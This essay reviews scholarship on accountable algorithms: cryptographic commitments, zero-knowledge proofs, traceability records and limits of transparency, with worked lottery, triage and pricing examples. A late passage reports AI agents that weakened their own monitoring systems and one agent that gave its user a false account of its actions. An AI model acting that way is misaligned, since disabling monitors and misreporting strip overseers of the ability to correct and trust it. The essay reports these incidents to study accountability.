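Fixing the rule in advance matters because a rule can look general and still target one person. A corrupt tax official who could guess what an enemy's return would contain might write an audit rule to catch it. US constitutional law has long opposed such rules. In 1894, the Supreme Court found that a woman had received due process because her rights were measured by general provisions and "not by laws made to affect her individually".

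### Four tools

Software verification proves mathematically that a program will always behave in a stated way, for example that it will never pay a benefit above the legal maximum. It is most needed where mistakes are dangerous. Regulators once approved a radiation machine based on its manufacturer's claims, and a subtle software bug then led to six accidents and three deaths. Airbus has verified some of its flight software, and researchers have verified the core of an operating system. Kroll and colleagues describe full verification as expensive specialist work, though they expected the cost to fall sharply. Verification also proves only that a program matches its written specification, so a verified program will still misapply the law if the specification misstates it.

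A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. One simple kind uses a hash function, $H$, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. An agency takes its rule, $m$, adds a long random key, $r$, and publishes

$$c = H(m, r)$$

The commitment is hiding, because nobody can work back from $c$ to the rule. It is also binding, because the agency has no practical way to find a different rule and key that give the same $c$. To open the commitment, the agency reveals $m$ and $r$, and anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the result with $c$. If the agency published $c$ in a newspaper in January, a court that checks it in June will know the agency settled on its rule by January.

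An agency could still publish a meaningless string or refuse to hand over the key. Outsiders would then know that it had misbehaved, but not how. A court could assume that the missing file would have hurt the agency's case, as US courts may already do when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ann has a red ball and a green ball, which look identical to Ben, who is colour-blind. Ben puts them behind his back, decides at random whether to swap them, shows them again and asks Ann whether he did. If the balls were the same colour, Ann could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 right answers, Ben can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

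An agency can use the same principle to prove that it carried out a calculation correctly. It publishes three commitments for each case: $A$ to its rule, $B$ to the person's data and $C$ to the decision. It then proves that the rule $p$, the data $x$ and the decision $y$ inside those commitments satisfy

$$y = p(x)$$

Anyone can check the proof without seeing the rule, the data or the decision. If $A$ is the same string in every case, the agency used the same rule for everyone. Kroll and colleagues add that an agency could prove that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's recorded gender had been different. If someone challenges the decision, a court can order the agency to open the commitments.

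None of this shows that the data were accurate. A lender could prove that it had applied its rule correctly even if the applicant's record listed a default that never happened.

The last tool makes random choices repeatable. The program derives all its random numbers from one short starting value, called a seed. The same seed always produces the same numbers, so anyone who has it can rerun the draw. The seed must come from a source that no interested party controls, which is hard to ensure. People can weight dice, or chill some lottery balls and pick out the cold ones. A US court convicted a Multi-State Lottery Association employee of installing software on the computer that controlled a draw and using it to buy winning tickets. Kroll and colleagues recommend mixing values from several sources, possibly including the people whose cases the agency will decide.

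### The visa lottery

Kroll and colleagues apply these tools to the US diversity visa lottery as it worked in 2016. Each year the lottery offered 50,000 permanent resident visas to people from countries underrepresented among immigrants. The State Department put the applicants from each country in random order and used a formula to determine how many to take from the top of each list. Officials then checked whether those people were eligible.

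Some applicants suspected that the government favoured its friends. This suspicion could endanger winners, because people at home might treat a visa as evidence of secret work for the United States. In the 2012 lottery, programming errors and lax management also led the Department to announce incorrect results.

Publishing everything would not have solved these problems. The program took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could reproduce a draw. Applicants also had good reason to keep their applications private. The Department could have published record numbers in place of names, but officials could then have attached a winning number to a favoured person afterwards. The redesign that Kroll and colleagues propose has five steps:

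1. Long before the draw, the Department publishes a commitment to its software in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.
2. It publishes a commitment to all the data in the applications.
3. It creates a seed by combining a number to which it committed earlier, random values from a public ceremony or independent organisations, and something specific to each application. Applicants could also supply PINs.
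4. It runs the software and announces the results.
5. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed software and data produce those results.

A court or auditor could later open the first commitment to check that the software follows the statute. Each winner could show a suspicious neighbour that the visa came from a fair draw. Kroll and colleagues outline this design without a full technical analysis. The visa lottery is an easy case in one respect, because Congress has made the rule public. A lender that kept its rule secret would be asking applicants to accept a proof about a rule they had never seen.

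### A lottery with five applicants

A much smaller lottery shows what the design can prevent. Five applicants, numbered 0 to 4, compete for one visa. The agency fixes the numbered list, secretly chooses the number 3 and publishes a commitment to it. The applicants then send in PINs of 2, 0, 4, 1 and 4, which add up to 11. The agency opens its commitment, and the winner is the remainder after dividing the total by five:

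$$(3 + 11) \bmod 5 = 14 \bmod 5 = 4$$

Applicant 4 gets the visa. If the agency chose its number at random, everyone had a one-in-five chance, whatever the PINs. If it chose 3 deliberately, the chances were still equal as long as one applicant picked a PIN at random and nobody who knew that PIN could change another number in response. The commitment needs its random key here too, because without it anyone could calculate the commitments to 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and see which one matched the agency's.

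| Attempt to cheat | What it would take in this lottery | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The agency changes its number after seeing the PINs | To make applicant 1 win, it would have to claim that its number was 0 | Prevented, because the commitment opens only to 3 |
| An applicant chooses a PIN that will make her win | Applicant 2 would need to send 2 instead of 4 | Prevented while the agency's number stays secret |
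| The agency renumbers the applicants after the draw | It would give number 4 to a friend | Prevented, because it fixed the list first |
| The agency dislikes the result and refuses to open its commitment | If it gets one new draw, its favourite's chance rises from 20% to 36% | Detected, but not prevented |
| The agency tells a friend its number and the other PINs | Applicant 2 learns that she should send 2, and wins | Not prevented |
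| The agency invents an entrant | It controls one of the five places and its PIN | Not prevented |

The agency can do the most damage by inventing an applicant. Suppose applicant 4 does not exist. The four real PINs add up to 7, and the agency's own number brings the total to 10. The agency waits until it has those PINs, then enters 4 as the fake applicant's PIN. This raises the total to 14, which makes applicant 4 the winner, and the agency can now give the visa to anyone it likes. The arithmetic is correct, so a zero-knowledge proof of the calculation would be valid.

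Drawing another random number in public after the PINs are in would prevent cheating through either the leak or the chosen PIN, but the invented entrant would still have a one-in-five chance of winning. In a lottery this small, someone might notice that applicant 4 was a stranger, but the visa lottery has to keep its list of applicants secret. In a footnote, Kroll and colleagues call such entries "shills", say that proving there are none is technically difficult, and refer readers to methods developed for secure electronic voting.

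### Regular but unjust

Kroll and colleagues concede that procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy, and that justifying a rule is a separate task. An agency could commit in advance to a rule that refuses everyone from one neighbourhood, apply it without exception and prove that it had done so. Kroll and colleagues regard regularity as a baseline, and want organisations to be able to prove other things as well.

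With the same tools, an organisation can prove that its secret rule has any property that a second, public program could check. The simplest is that the rule does not use race or gender. Kroll and colleagues consider this inadequate, because a postcode can stand in for race. They describe several stricter conditions, including one from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues that gives similar people similar chances. For a loan, it could take this form:

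$$\bigl|P(\text{loan} \mid x) - P(\text{loan} \mid y)\bigr| \le d(x, y)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are two applicants, and $d(x, y)$ measures how much they differ in ways that matter for the loan. If $d(x, y)$ is 0.05, their chances of approval may differ by at most five percentage points. Somebody has to decide which differences matter and how much, which is another of the moral choices Mittelstadt described.

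Kroll and colleagues leave that choice to policymakers and expect courts to review many of the results. They recognize that policymakers may avoid choosing, since legislators often write vague laws when they cannot agree on details or foresee every case. Judges then fill the gaps one dispute at a time. When an agency turns a vague law into software, a programmer fills the gaps for everyone at once, usually without expertise in the policy or any duty to answer to voters. Kroll and colleagues suggest that legislators specify the properties the software must have and require developers to make them provable. The value of a proof of fairness therefore depends on the definition of fairness chosen.

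Pauline Kim, a law professor, argues in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that technical tools will fail to prevent discrimination even when everyone agrees on how to define it, because the causes of bias often lie outside the code. Suppose an employer looks for leadership, and its supervisors rate men's leadership too generously. A model could satisfy Dwork's condition by giving similar chances to people with similar ratings, and the employer could obtain a valid proof that the model was fair, but it would still put women at a disadvantage.

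Kim makes a similar objection to another of the proposed tools. Kroll and colleagues suggest that a hiring model trained on biased records should sometimes recommend people it predicts will do badly, so that their actual performance can correct it. This works if the records contain too few women. But if supervisors undervalue women, or harassment makes it harder for women to do their jobs, the new records will repeat the old bias. The employer would also have to hire some people at random and hide from their supervisors which ones they were. Banks would have to take similar risks with loans, and parole boards with prisoners.

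Kim concludes that organisations must audit the results of their decisions for each group. She accepts that an audit cannot show exactly how a difference between groups arose, but it can reveal one that nobody intended. Amsterdam's experience supports her. The city could in principle have proved that Smart Check scored every application under the same rule, but it had to measure the results to find the model's bias against women.

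The two sides also disagree about US law. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because nearly all the promotions would have gone to white firefighters. Kroll and colleagues infer that the law may stop an organisation from correcting an algorithm after finding that it disadvantages a group, which would be another reason to design for fairness from the start. Kim calls this a misreading, arguing that the Court was protecting particular people who had spent time and money preparing for an exam on announced terms. Job applicants have no comparable claim to an unchanged hiring model, so on her reading an employer may correct its model for future applicants.

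Kim supports this with two later cases. Courts rejected a white police officer's complaint about a new promotion exam in Buffalo and a white firefighter's complaint that Mount Vernon had let an old list of candidates expire. Her reading seems better, because the Supreme Court said in *Ricci* that employers may consider fairness to all races while they design a test, and revising a model for next year's applicants is hard to distinguish from designing a new one.

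On the larger question, Kroll and colleagues are closer to Kim than their exchange suggests. They say that organisations can use their tools alongside audits, and Kim agrees that it is better to design for fairness than to repair a system later. Commitments can also make audits more useful, because an auditor who has tested a model can check it against the published commitment and so confirm that the organisation uses the model it submitted. According to The Regulatory Review's *Governing Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026), Kim now also argues that fair algorithms require broader systems of regulation in addition to anti-discrimination law.

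### Proofs about machine-learning models

Kroll and colleagues warned that their methods could be inefficient for some applications. Large machine-learning models are an extreme case, because they perform billions of calculations for each output and the proof has to cover all of them. Researchers can now produce such proofs for language models, but the process is still slow.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives figures for zkLLM, a proof system tested on Llama-2-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters. The system took 388.3 seconds to prove that the model had produced one output correctly. The proof was 183 kilobytes and took 2.36 seconds to check. The organisation would therefore do almost all the computing, and an applicant could check a proof easily. At that speed, an office that used the model once in each of 1,000 cases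 would need about four and a half days of computing to prove all the outputs correct.

The same paper introduces a much faster method. The organisation commits to all the intermediate values in the model's calculation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals a few of them. Checking takes 12.44 milliseconds, although the proof grows to about 1.7 megabytes. zkLLM's guarantee depends on standard cryptographic assumptions, while the faster method's depends, roughly, on the assumption that different models produce recognisably different intermediate values. Because the faster method reveals some of those values, it also keeps less secret than a zero-knowledge proof would.

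A language model is a series of layers, each processing the output of the one before. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a way to prove each layer separately, using hashes to link each layer's output to the next layer's input. With enough computers working in parallel, the total time is the time needed to run the model plus the time for the slowest single proof. The proofs take up about 6.9 kilobytes per layer in models whose layers are up to 768 numbers wide, whereas the layers of Llama-2-7B are 4,096 wide.

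These systems prove that an organisation ran a particular model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) deals with proving how a developer trained a language model. Such a proof could show that the developer used the data it had committed to, but it would not answer Kim's objection, because the data could still contain the supervisors' biased ratings.

Many of the decisions that worried Kroll and colleagues don't involve a language model. A welfare model with 15 inputs, like Amsterdam's, normally performs far fewer calculations than a language model, so proofs about it should take much less time and computing power. The slowness of proofs for language models is therefore not a good reason for an office that uses a small model to go without them. A more serious limitation is that a proof about a model covers only the model's output. In Amsterdam, an employee checked each application that the model selected, and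 no proof about the model could show that employees treated those applicants alike. An investigator would need records of what people did and why, a subject that Kroll took up in later papers.

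## The case against inscrutability: Kroll on design records and traceability

Organisations sometimes excuse a lack of design records by saying that AI systems are black boxes that nobody can understand. Kroll (2018) replies in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that people can always ask why someone built a system and why they thought it was good enough to use.

A rocket accident shows how much those questions can add. In *Accountability in Computer Systems*, Kroll (2020) describes the first launch of Ariane 5, in June 1996. After 37 seconds, software crashed when it tried to convert a number into a format too small to hold it. The rocket veered off course and destroyed itself, at a cost of about $370 million. Engineers could fully explain the software failure, but that explanation didn't account for the accident. The software was useful only on the ground, and engineers had let it keep running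 after liftoff in case the launch was briefly delayed. For efficiency, they had also left out a safeguard when designing the earlier Ariane 4, and that decision carried over with the code.

### The argument

Kroll doesn't number his premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People build every software system for some purpose.
2. Whoever puts a system into use has judged, at least informally, that it is fit for that purpose.
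3. That judgement has reasons behind it, such as what the system should achieve, what its designers assumed, which alternatives they rejected and how they tested it.
4. Other people can demand these reasons and examine them, even if nobody can follow the system's calculations.
5. Someone who knows the reasons, and can measure what the system does, understands it well enough to govern it.
6. Therefore no system is wholly inscrutable.
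7. When outsiders can't understand a system, its controllers have withheld their reasons, never worked them out, or built the system in a way that makes checking difficult. These are all choices.
8. Therefore a system's opacity to outsiders comes from power and design choices, and not from technical complexity.

The conclusion contradicts Burrell, who counted complexity as a source of opacity in its own right. Kroll answers in a footnote that complexity is also a choice, since aircraft systems are complex and still have strong safety guarantees. The comparison is limited because aircraft engineers decide what the software must do and then check it against those requirements, whereas a machine-learning model gets its rule from data. Kroll conceded in 2020 that such a rule "escapes even the basic level of scrutiny" that rules written by engineers and policymakers receive.

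The argument doesn't need people's reasons for adopting a system to be good, so the third premise can hold even if they adopt one for poor reasons or because a competitor has one. If a hospital can say only that its model was cheap, a regulator can act on that answer. The fifth premise is the most contestable, because it replaces knowledge of how a system calculates with knowledge of why people trusted it, and for some systems that may not be enough.

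### Two ways to understand a system

In logic, an intensional definition of a set gives a rule, such as "even numbers between 1 and 9", while an extensional definition lists the members, here 2, 4, 6 and 8. Kroll borrows these terms for two kinds of knowledge about software.

Intensional understanding covers a system's goals, its requirements and the choices its designers made. Aircraft designers might start by requiring that the control surfaces always respond when the pilot moves a control. They might then require several motors for each surface, so that the others can take over if one fails. A reviewer who knows this can see why the aircraft has the extra motors without tracing electrical signals. In fields where failures can kill, developers also write an assurance case, a document that sets out evidence meant to convince a sceptical expert that the system works as intended. Software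 tests also help reviewers, because they record what the developers expected the program to do.

Kroll wants designers to say who set the requirements and how, which alternatives they considered, and why they rejected them. If the system has a harmful effect, they should say whether any available design would have avoided it. They should also say how they know that the system meets its requirements in practice. Disclosing the code would leave most of this out.

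Extensional understanding comes from studying a system's inputs, outputs and outcomes. Auditors can gain it without the designers' help, as journalists did when they examined COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to assess the risk that defendants will reoffend. Designers need it too, because they can't foresee every situation in which their system will be used and the world changes after they collect their data.

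A model's outputs can look fairer while the outcomes for people get worse. Kroll considers a lender whose model underrates a minority group. Raising the scores of everyone in the group would make the outputs look fairer, and an auditor who looked only at the scores would record an improvement. But if the model is bad at recognising which members can afford a loan, some of the new loans will go to people who can't repay them, and the group may end up with more defaults and heavier debts.

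### Why Kroll rejects a right to explanation

Kroll thinks a legal right to an explanation of decisions about oneself is the wrong remedy for opaque systems, though many people who worry about them want one. Discrimination often shows up only across many cases, so a woman who learns why a welfare model flagged her application still can't tell whether it flags women more often than men. She may not learn much about her own case either, because explanations usually describe the calculation and leave out why anyone thought it suitable. The organisation also keeps all its power to choose the model, the data and the goal.

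Explanations can even mislead. Kroll warns that they may be "just-so" stories, after Rudyard Kipling's fanciful tales of how animals got their features. In one of Kroll's examples, a credit model learns to treat a borrower's clothes as a sign of income. The lender could truthfully tell an applicant that her cheap clothes had suggested a low income, which might sound sensible. But good clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and an applicant could borrow a suit. The plausible explanation makes a bad measure look like a good one. Kroll thinks proper testing should have ruled the model out before it scored anybody. Systems can also produce explanations for their wrong answers, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer with too little checking, makes people more likely to believe them.

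All this shows that explanations for individuals can't replace a review of the whole system, but individuals may still need them. The lender's design documents could be impeccable and still not help an applicant with a mistake in her file. Kroll partly allows for such cases by counting US notices of adverse credit decisions, and European rights to see and correct personal data, among the ways to review a system's outputs. He also accepts that examining a design and explaining single outputs can support each other.

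Kroll proposes that explanations should cover the decisions designers made, because "such information is always available". That claim is too strong, since he says in the same paper that the people who need design information for a review generally can't get it, and that badly documented development is remarkably common.

### Inadequate technology as malpractice

Some legal scholars compare the harm algorithms do to pollution, a side effect nobody could have foreseen in detail, but Kroll objects that this excuses failures before they happen. Even if designers can't predict every result, they can consult outside experts and the people affected, test for harmful effects and limit what a system may do. If a company applies a learning method to data without asking what the results should capture, and harm follows, Kroll would call this malpractice by the company rather than inscrutability in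 the system.

Doctors can't foresee every outcome either, but the law punishes those who fall below a standard of care. A mistake is malpractice only if more responsible conduct would have avoided the harm. Amsterdam's officials would probably pass this test, since they measured their model's bias during a pilot and then abandoned it. An office that put the same model into full use without measuring anything would fail.

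Between those two cases the standard is unclear. Kroll admits that what counts as sufficiently responsible behaviour is "almost entirely unexplored". Courts that judge doctors have the detailed norms and precedents that Mittelstadt found missing in AI. Kroll's one concrete example of malpractice is failing to make a system reproducible when it should be. Engineers can use a seed to make even a random draw repeatable, so they have no technical excuse. Most other failings can't be judged this way until someone writes a standard for them.

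### What traceability requires

In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), Kroll treated the demand for reasons as a demand for records. Traceability is the ability to follow a system's behaviour back through records to the choices and people behind it. The records must show how the system worked, how its makers created it and for what purpose, so that a reader can see why it behaves as it does. Kroll drew a set of software requirements from descriptions of traceability in AI principles and policy documents from around the world, then matched them to the available tools and identified requirements that existing tools could not meet.

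Official definitions of traceability vary in how much they cover. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) applies it to development and testing, operation, users' behaviour and auditing. It also warns that adversaries might use access to audit trails to work out how to attack a system. An international software standard, quoted in *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), defines traceability only as the degree to which people can establish relationships between items such as requirements, system elements and tasks. A company could largely meet that definition with consistent reference numbers. Its files would show which test belonged to which requirement, but Kroll would also want them to show why anyone had chosen the requirement.

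Nobody can record everything, so Kroll suggests that an organisation first settle who must answer to whom, and for what. It then works out what the overseer will need to ask and keeps the records needed to answer those questions. The records must describe what happened accurately, and nobody should be able to alter them unnoticed. The overseer must be able to confirm both points, because there is no real oversight if a company can fake its compliance. Cryptographic commitments can help show that nobody has changed a file.

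AI agents carry out long series of actions with little supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides responsibility for logging what they do between developers and the organisations that deploy them. Developers build logs that capture the agent's inputs, tool use, outputs and reasoning, including plans it rejected. Deployers adapt the logging to their own setting and protect it from tampering.

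Logs of this kind can still leave out human decisions. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) observe that developers' tools often track data, code and test results but omit who approved a change, on what conditions and why. They propose an audit trail that puts approvals and waivers in the same dated record as technical events, and have published software that adds it to common ways of building language-model systems.

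### Records for a hospital triage model

Kroll's example of a triage model, which estimates how urgently each patient needs care, shows what these records are for. Researchers built a system to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Their models rated patients with asthma as lower risk, although doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous. This happened because a hospital rule sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where closer monitoring and more aggressive treatment improved their outcomes.

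Suppose 5% of the asthma patients died in intensive care, 15% would have died without it, and 10% of the other patients died on ordinary wards. A model would learn the 5% and the 10%, and a test on the hospital's past records would confirm both figures. The model would still be dangerous for triage, because a nurse deciding whether to send an asthma patient to intensive care needs to know the 15%.

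The table applies Kroll's approach, and the events that Ojewale and colleagues want organisations to log, to a model of this kind.

| Question after something goes wrong | Record | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the hospital want a model? | Purpose, intended patients, alternatives considered and reasons for rejecting them | Hospital managers |
| What does the score mean? | The outcome it predicts, the source of the data, and hospital rules that affected treatment | Developer, with the hospital's doctors |
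| Why did anyone think it was good enough? | Required accuracy, test results for each group of patients, known weaknesses, doctors' objections, and the name of the person who approved it | Hospital approval committee |
| What did it do for this patient? | Model version, settings, data entered, score and time | Developer builds the automatic log, hospital protects it |
| What did staff do with the score? | The nurse's decision, and the reason for any departure from the score | Triage staff |
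| Who changed the model or its use? | Each change, its reason, and who approved it or waived a check | Developer and hospital |
| Did it keep working? | Deaths and delays by group, changes in treatment rules, and the response to complaints | Hospital safety office |

Suppose a patient with asthma and pneumonia arrives at the emergency department, gets a low score, goes home and dies. The log records the score and that the nurse followed it, and an explanation of the score would show that asthma had lowered it. Neither is enough to establish who was at fault. If the developer never asked how the hospital treated asthma patients, the developer failed to check a basic assumption. If a doctor had pointed out the problem and a manager approved the model anyway, the manager is accountable. Perhaps the committee had approved the model only for patients already in intensive care, and someone later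 switched it on in the emergency department. The score and its explanation would be the same in all three cases, and only the other records could show which one had happened.

The pneumonia study also counts against Kroll to some extent. Doctors could object to what the models had learned about asthma only because someone had discovered it. A design review might have caught the problem if a reviewer had thought to ask about the rule on intensive care, but hospitals have so many rules that a reviewer could easily miss that one. Reviewers have a better idea of what to ask when they can see what a model has learned.

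Kroll also says that records do little for accountability if people ignore them, and *From Traceability to Justifiability* adds that a traced record does not establish whether the evidence justified the decision. A file can prove that a committee saw a test result before it approved the triage model, but someone still has to judge whether the test was adequate. Managers who fear a lawsuit may also write down as little as they can. Kroll thinks documentation is useful largely because producing it forces an organisation to think about how its system will look to others. That benefit disappears if staff fill in the forms afterwards to satisfy an inspector.

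### Language models and unexplained behaviour

Kroll's argument is harder to sustain for large language models than for a triage model. Their developers often train them for general use and leave other organisations to choose a particular purpose. Several parties therefore judge whether a model is fit for use, and each may know little about the others' reasons.

Ojewale and colleagues imagine a health system that uses a vendor's language model to draft notes of patients' visits. Months later, its safety office finds delays in following up abnormal test results, many of them in cases where the clinician had used the drafts. Investigators would need to know which version of the model and which instructions were in use, how often clinicians accepted drafts almost unchanged, and who approved the move from a small trial to wider use. In practice they would probably have to search the vendor's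 documents, configuration files and emails. Ojewale and colleagues want every organisation in the chain to use shared identifiers and log each handover, so that investigators can join the records. Kroll's premise about purpose would still hold, because the health system chose a use for the model and can give its reasons.

The premise about understanding is harder to defend. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, argues that explaining the behaviour of AI systems will become harder, and perhaps intractable, as models grow. Even the companies that make the models sometimes can't explain their behaviour. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two incidents in which its agents had weakened the systems monitoring them for misbehaviour. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company did not yet have a "satisfying explanation".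 The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reported that it had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

OpenAI had records of what the agents had done and could say that they had treated routine instructions as permission. But those facts fit both explanations. Anyone deciding whether to keep using the agents would want to know which one is right, because clearer instructions might fix excessive zeal, whereas a tendency to evade monitoring would be a reason to distrust the agents in other work too.

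Kroll's likely reply is inferred from two of his earlier works, neither of which discusses such agents. In 2018 he wrote that technologists who say they cannot understand an algorithm are looking at it "too mechanistically", and that understanding a system may take experiments or new data. OpenAI is already developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring. In 2020 Kroll pointed out that nobody explains an official's decisions by describing brain activity, and that bureaucracies rely on justifications at a more useful level. He would probably say that OpenAI can find out how often its agents behave this way, under what conditions, and which safeguards stop them. He would probably add that using the agents for a task would be malpractice if OpenAI could not learn enough to show they were fit for it.

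This reply is convincing about responsibility but less so about understanding. Institutions can do without records of what happens in an official's brain because they have long experience of how people behave and can question and discipline the official. They have far less experience of agents, and questioning an agent is unreliable. In one of the two incidents, the agent gave its user a false account of what it had done. Tests help, but they cover only the situations that testers think of, and Kroll accepts that audits aren't guaranteed to uncover a system's mechanisms.

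Kroll's claim that a system's mechanisms "can always be examined and explained" is therefore doubtful for language models. OpenAI made its statement only about two weeks after the incidents and may still find the cause. The incidents therefore don't prove that no explanation exists, but they show that a company may have to decide whether to keep a system in use before it has an explanation.

The duty to justify that decision doesn't depend on a full explanation. A company can say what it tested, what it still doesn't know, what limits it has set and who approved the system. It then has to justify its ignorance too. That ignorance may be acceptable for an agent that drafts code for a programmer to check. A hospital that wanted the same agent to run triage would need much stronger evidence, and unexplained behaviour of this kind would be a good reason to refuse.

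## The case for wider transparency: Larsson and Heintz

Design records like those Kroll wants would help a regulator investigating an online shop, but they would do little for a customer who doesn't know that a model set the price she paid. Stefan Larsson, who studies technology and law at Lund University, and Fredrik Heintz, a computer scientist at Linköping University, think the key question is who should be able to understand a system. In their 2020 paper, they argue that people often need to know about much more than the model.

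### From algorithms to AI systems

Larsson and Heintz prefer the phrase "transparency in AI" to the more common "algorithmic transparency". To a computer scientist, an algorithm is a finite series of steps for solving a class of problems. Writers on governance use the word more loosely. Larsson and Heintz cite, for example, a report on algorithmic transparency for the European Parliament, which listed the algorithm itself as only one of seven things to address, alongside data, goals, outcomes, compliance, influence and usage. A company that had to make its "algorithm" transparent could therefore hand over its code and claim to have complied.

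Like Kroll and colleagues, Larsson and Heintz think code reveals little about a system that learns from data. They also hope a broader term will connect researchers who study how to hold algorithms to account with those who build explanation methods.

The term "AI" is also imprecise. Larsson and Heintz acknowledge that researchers have defined intelligence in at least 70 ways, and that people tend to stop calling a technique AI once it works. They still prefer the term because it suggests a whole system rather than one component. The advantage seems modest, since a regulator would have to list what companies must disclose whichever word the law used.

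### Knowing as seeing

People often talk about understanding as if it were sight, as when they "see" a point, ask for a "clear" answer or complain of being "kept in the dark". Larsson and Heintz draw on the linguist Michael Reddy and later work on metaphor to argue that "transparency" and its opposite, the "black box", are expressions of this kind. Because people value knowledge, the word "transparency" makes disclosure sound good before anyone has checked its effects.

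The metaphor shows why people might expect too much of disclosure, but not that disclosure fails. For evidence, Larsson and Heintz turn to cases such as Crain's study of data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal data. Crain found that the industry's structure severely limited what transparency could achieve, and warned that transparency could create "an illusion of reform" while helping companies avoid stricter regulation. Openness can also do harm. Researchers had pointed out how transparent social media platforms were several years before Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data for political targeting.

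*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) describes ten limits of transparency. Some organisations are powerful enough to survive exposure, and others hide an important record among hundreds of reams of paper. Disclosure also leaves individuals to find and interpret the information. Even complete access to a system may not be enough to explain a failure. When Google's photo app labelled Black people "gorillas", its engineers could inspect the whole system but could not say precisely where the problem lay.

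Ananny and Crawford therefore want investigators to look across a system as well as inside it, by studying how code, data, people and institutions affect each other. For the photo app, an investigator might ask who chose the training pictures, who tested the app and who could have delayed its release. Kroll would ask similar questions, though he is more confident that the answers would make the system understandable.

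### Six matters in one price

Larsson and Heintz list six matters that explanation methods leave out. An invented online shop can illustrate all six. It sells a vacuum cleaner for €95, €100 or €105, depending on how much a model predicts each visitor will pay. The model uses the visitor's phone, postcode and browsing history, and an income score the shop buys from a data broker. One visitor, Maria, pays €105. An explanation method might correctly show that her postcode and income score raised the price.

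The shop may refuse to tell her even that, because its pricing model is a trade secret that a competitor could copy. Larsson and Heintz list such ownership claims first among the six matters.

The second is that people may abuse openness. If the shop revealed that customers get a lower price by leaving the vacuum cleaner in their basket overnight, many would do it. Larsson and Heintz note that such gaming can affect anything from trending topics on Twitter to security and welfare. The risk of gaming is a better reason for secrecy in welfare, where it could divert money from people in need, than in this shop, which would mainly lose some profit.

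User literacy also matters. Maria might not learn much from an accurate explanation without some understanding of data and algorithms. She may not know, for example, that online prices can differ between customers, or that an income score is a guess made by a company she has never dealt with.

Symbols and metaphors also affect what Maria understands. The shop could display "your personal price" beside a picture of a gift, even though she is paying the highest price. The form of the explanation may not suit her either. Larsson and Heintz cite research showing that people usually want to know why one thing happened and not another, and expect a few selected causes. Maria wants to know why she paid €105 when her sister paid €95. Shapley values that start from the average price would not directly answer that question.

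The fifth matter is the market for personal data. The broker may have worked out Maria's income score from a loyalty card, a phone app and other brokers' data, and the shop may not know which sources the broker used. If the score is wrong and the shop corrects it in its own files, the broker could still sell the wrong score to someone else.

Finally, personalised outcomes can hide a pattern from the authorities that are supposed to find it. Suppose that the shop's customers come from two districts, Northside and Southside, and pay these prices:

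| Price | Northside customers | Southside customers |
|---|---|---|
| €105 | 50% | 20% |
| €100 | 30% | 30% |
| €95 | 20% | 50% |
| Average | €101.50 | €98.50 |

Northside customers pay €3 more on average, but each customer sees only one price. If one customer from each district, chosen at random, compared receipts, there would be a 45% chance that the Northside customer had paid the same or less. An inspector who made 100 test purchases from each district would almost certainly detect the gap, but would first have to think of comparing the districts and create accounts that the model treated like those of real residents. With the shop's sales records, the inspector could calculate the two averages directly.

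Trade secrets and abuse are reasons for withholding information, while the other four matters limit what people can learn from the information they get. Publishing everything would therefore not be the answer. Larsson and Heintz conclude that transparency in AI requires balancing interests and is a governance challenge that will need researchers from several disciplines. In the shop's case, somebody has to decide what Maria, the public and the inspector may each see.

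### From principles to procedures

Larsson (2020), in *On the Governance of Artificial Intelligence through Ethics Guidelines*, argues that AI ethics guidelines are strong on principles but weak on procedures for carrying them out. The article focuses on guidelines by 52 experts appointed by the European Commission. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, complained that industry representatives and their allies had weakened draft bans on uses such as autonomous weapons, and called the process "ethics washing".

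Larsson accepts that companies may use ethics to avoid regulation but thinks the speed of AI development may matter just as much, because guidelines are quicker to write than laws. If speed is the main reason, procedures should follow as a natural second stage, but companies will resist that stage if they wanted guidelines because they were unenforceable. The experts took a step towards procedures by writing an assessment list, which more than 350 organisations tested. Larsson expects much of the remaining work to fall to national supervisory authorities, which will need new methods and closer cooperation.

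The article also borrows the idea that transparency is a "pro-ethical condition", meaning that it can help or hinder ethical principles but is not one itself. Publishing the shop's average price for each district would help people judge whether its pricing was fair, but publishing every customer's income score would invade their privacy.

In *Four Facets of AI Transparency*, Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues (2023) reorganise the subject under four headings: explanation, mediation, literacy and legal trade-offs. Mediation covers the words, images and screens through which information reaches people. It matters for cookie consent notices, which should tell people how companies collect and use their data. But several studies have found that most consumers don't understand these notices, and that people ignore them because they contain so much information.

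The four-facets chapter takes a more critical view of AI literacy than the 2020 paper, which connected literacy to education. Larsson and colleagues agree that AI literacy can empower people but warn that governments and companies may use it to make individuals responsible for scrutinising AI. Maria could take a course on pricing algorithms and still be unable to change her price.

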